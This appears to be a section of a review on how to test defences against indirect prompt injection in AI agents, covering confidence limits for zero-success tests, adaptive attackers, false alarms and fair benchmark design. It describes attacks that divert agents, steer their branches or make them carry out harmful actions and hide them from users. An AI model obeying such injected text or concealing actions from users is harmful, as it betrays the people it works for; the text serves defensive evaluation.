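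Untrusted text can reach the planner if a developer forgets to label it. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer. Testers can check for leaks by putting a harmless, unique string in every untrusted source and searching the planner's input, including error messages, for it. This finds copied text but could miss a paraphrase, so testers also need to trace which components can send text to the planner.

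### No successes in 129 scenarios

If an attack has a true success rate of p per scenario, the chance of no successes in 129 independent scenarios is (1 − p)¹²⁹. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%, so a test with no successes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate up to that value. The table shows the same limit for other numbers of scenarios.

| Independent scenarios without a success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
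|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Testers made ten attempts in each of the 129 scenarios. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the limit would fall to about 0.23%, but attempts in the same scenario are not independent. In Anthropic's computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. More attempts in one scenario provide little information about the others, just as Dorzhiev's repeated runs of one text provided little about other texts.

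Even the 2.3% applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test. Anthropic chose the scenarios, and if the testers reused the same few ideas, the 129 results are not fully independent.

A stronger attacker can greatly change a test's result. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking once had an attack success rate of 0% in Anthropic's computer-use test. Anthropic then obtained a stronger version of the automated attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 28.0% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios when allowed up to 200 attempts. The earlier 0% therefore mostly reflected the attacker's weakness.

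### A 17.8% success rate per attempt

Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 17.8% of single attempts in the harder test. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts with a probability of:

1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 86%

After 200 attempts, success would be practically certain in every scenario, but the measured 78.6% suggests that three of the 14 scenarios resisted throughout.

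If those three scenarios can never fail and the other 11 are equally vulnerable, the rate in each of the 11 must be about 22.7% to give an average of 17.8%. After ten attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in about 73% of all scenarios, not 86%. The average therefore greatly overstates the risk for a user in one of the three resistant scenarios and understates the risk from a persistent attacker for a user in any of the others.

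A safeguard can therefore reduce one rate much more than the other. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, Anthropic's probes cut the share of computer-use attack attempts that succeeded from 7.14% to 5.11%, yet the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. The rise could be chance, but the results give no sign that the probes protected more scenarios. A report should give both rates and, ideally, the result for each scenario.

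Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use, because in its test the model always encounters the injection and the attacker gets many chances to refine it.

### Solved once in five tries

Repeated tries also raise the task score. In Foerster and colleagues' tests with Claude, CaMeL-NOVA's score rose from 28% with one try to 57% with five, but a user benefits only if something can pick a successful plan. Picking one of the five at random would bring the score back to about 28%. A selector that picks a working plan 80% of the time, when there is one, would reach about 46%. If the choice depends on what appears on the screen after the plans run, an attacker's text could also influence it.

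Giving an agent more tries at a task also gives the attacker more chances. If a false cookie notice diverts the agent in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, there is a 41% chance that it diverts at least one of five runs. A paper that reports the task score over five tries should therefore report the attack success rate over the same five tries.

### Choices that change the result

A sound test gives the agent a real user task that competes with the injection. Guo and colleagues did this in their phone study. Li and colleagues gave their robots no task, which was reasonable for studying idle robots, but we can infer little from the results about an agent that is already busy.

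The choice of injected task also affects test results. Jia and colleagues require it to have a different correct answer from the user's task, so that an ordinary mistake is less likely to look like a successful attack. They criticise the original tests of StruQ and SecAlign for often using only one injected instruction, since a model that resists one instruction may follow others. When they varied the tasks, both defences were vulnerable even to existing attacks.

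A test can't show whether a defence works if an undefended agent already passes it. In a trial by Narisetty and colleagues, a small Qwen agent with no defence never fell for an injection in office tasks, apparently because many of those tasks only asked it to read and summarise. The rate was also zero with a defence added, so the office tasks gave no evidence that the defence worked. In Slack tasks, where the agent was already posting messages, it fell for 58% of injections without a defence.

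Researchers also have to decide how far an attack must get before it counts as a success. *AgentHijack* followed each attack through to its effect on the computer. Guo and colleagues scored only one action on a still screenshot, so their success rates don't show how often an attack would have caused harm.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with an even stricter test, in which an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. In the competition, 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. The same attempts could have produced higher rates without the requirement to hide the action.

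### Whether the attacker adapts

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that researchers generally designed and tested spotlighting and similar defences using fixed sets of handwritten attacks. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues showed with AdaptiveVPI how misleading such tests can be, since SnapGuard looked strong until the attacker could change the pages.

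The results of a test with a fixed set of attacks also depend on which models the attacks were collected from. In the public competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. A robust model can therefore look safe in a test that uses attacks collected from a vulnerable one.

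Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops security tools for agents, argue that structural defences have the same gap in their evidence. They tested Progent, which checks every tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. Progent cut the average success rate of a fixed attack across three settings from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack that tried to get the rules relaxed succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

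The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, so it was probably a weak attack. The researchers suspect that disguising the harmful action also made the agent less likely to carry it out. A real attacker would use whichever method worked better. Taking the higher success rate in each setting gives an average of 4.8%, still far below the undefended rate. The study covers one small agent, eight user tasks per setting and one adaptive method, so it doesn't show how well Progent would work against a stronger attacker.

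Testing an isolated planner with more injected orders would mostly show whether the software works as designed. An adaptive test should also target the assumptions and the values the plan uses. Narisetty and colleagues propose an attacker who knows the policy and tries to obtain false labels, talk the user into approving an action, or exploit side channels. Foerster and colleagues similarly attacked their own system with branch steering and found a weakness that an ordinary injection test would have missed.

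### False alarms and lost work

A test also needs harmless inputs to measure false alarms, because a detector could stop every attack by blocking every page. In the AdaptiveVPI study, for example, the retrained detector wrongly flagged legitimate pop-ups.

Jia and colleagues recommend reporting how often a detector flags harmless inputs and how often it misses attacks. Some studies give only the AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless inputs. But a detector also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and one with a high AUC can still have a poor threshold. For example, Narisetty and colleagues report that Attention Tracker had a perfect AUC on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks in another test.

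Even a low false alarm rate can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one page in 10,000 contains an attack, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate will stop the agent on about 100 harmless pages for every page that contains an attack. Anthropic reports that new safeguards released with Opus 4.6 produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic than the previous ones. In a browser test with 389 scenarios, attacks succeeded in three with the new safeguards and one with the old. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the change looks worthwhile.

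Tests should also report a task score alongside the security score, because an agent that gives up whenever it meets an injection would score perfectly on security. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for 8.4% of attacks and GPT-4o-mini for 33.8%. But the attacks lowered Haiku's task score more, from 75.0% to 52.6%, compared with 77.5% to 62.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

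Those scores come from a language model acting as judge. When executable tests judged the results instead, GPT-4o-mini's score without attacks was 37.5%, less than half its score from the language model. The average attack success rate also fell, from 19.6% to 15.4%.

Automatic checks can also be wrong. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a check in AgentDojo that required exactly one new message in a mailbox, so an agent that had done the user's task was marked as failing if an attack also caused a second message. Correcting such checks and the placement of some injections raised the task score under attack by more than 18%.

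Some defence papers report how often a judge prefers the defended model's answers to those of a reference model. Jia and colleagues object that both the defended and undefended models can beat a weak reference while still giving poor answers. They therefore also want papers to report the share of tasks each model gets right.

### Comparing a trained model with an isolated design

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between a model trained to resist injection and an isolated design on visual input. Foerster and colleagues compared their system's task performance with that of agents without an added defence, but tested branch steering only on their own system. Zingrillo and colleagues attacked both an ordinary agent and CaMeL-NOVA, but they used a benchmark designed around branch steering, which isolation doesn't prevent.

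A fair comparison would need to test an ordinary model and a version of it trained to resist injection, each with and without an isolated planner. Both models could come from ERASE, for which Hong and colleagues trained an open model whose original version is also available. The comparison would separate the effect of training from that of isolation, and show whether a trained perception module makes fewer false reports.

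The planner has to be equally capable in every system. Otherwise the comparison would repeat a problem in the CaMeL-NOVA results, where GPT-5 took over planning from a much smaller model. The choice of model can greatly change an isolated design's results. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, but later tests with other models found much larger losses.

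All four systems should have the same tasks, step limit and number of tries. The attacks should appear only in the pixels, because a system that also reads the page's code might detect them in the code. The attacks should include both injected orders and false information, since a test with only orders would favour isolation and one with only false information would not show its main benefit.

Each system also needs its own adaptive attacker, and all the attackers need the same budget. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the Gray Swan benchmark isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. Anthropic also tested Claude without safeguards, but tested other companies' models through public services that may include some. A fair test would include safeguards for every system or for none.

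Finally, the tasks should include some whose steps depend on what appears on the screen. An isolated planner will fail many of these, so leaving them out would hide its main drawback. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of scenarios are vulnerable, each system would need to go through about 300 independent scenarios without a successful attack, compared with the 14 scenarios in Anthropic's computer-use test.
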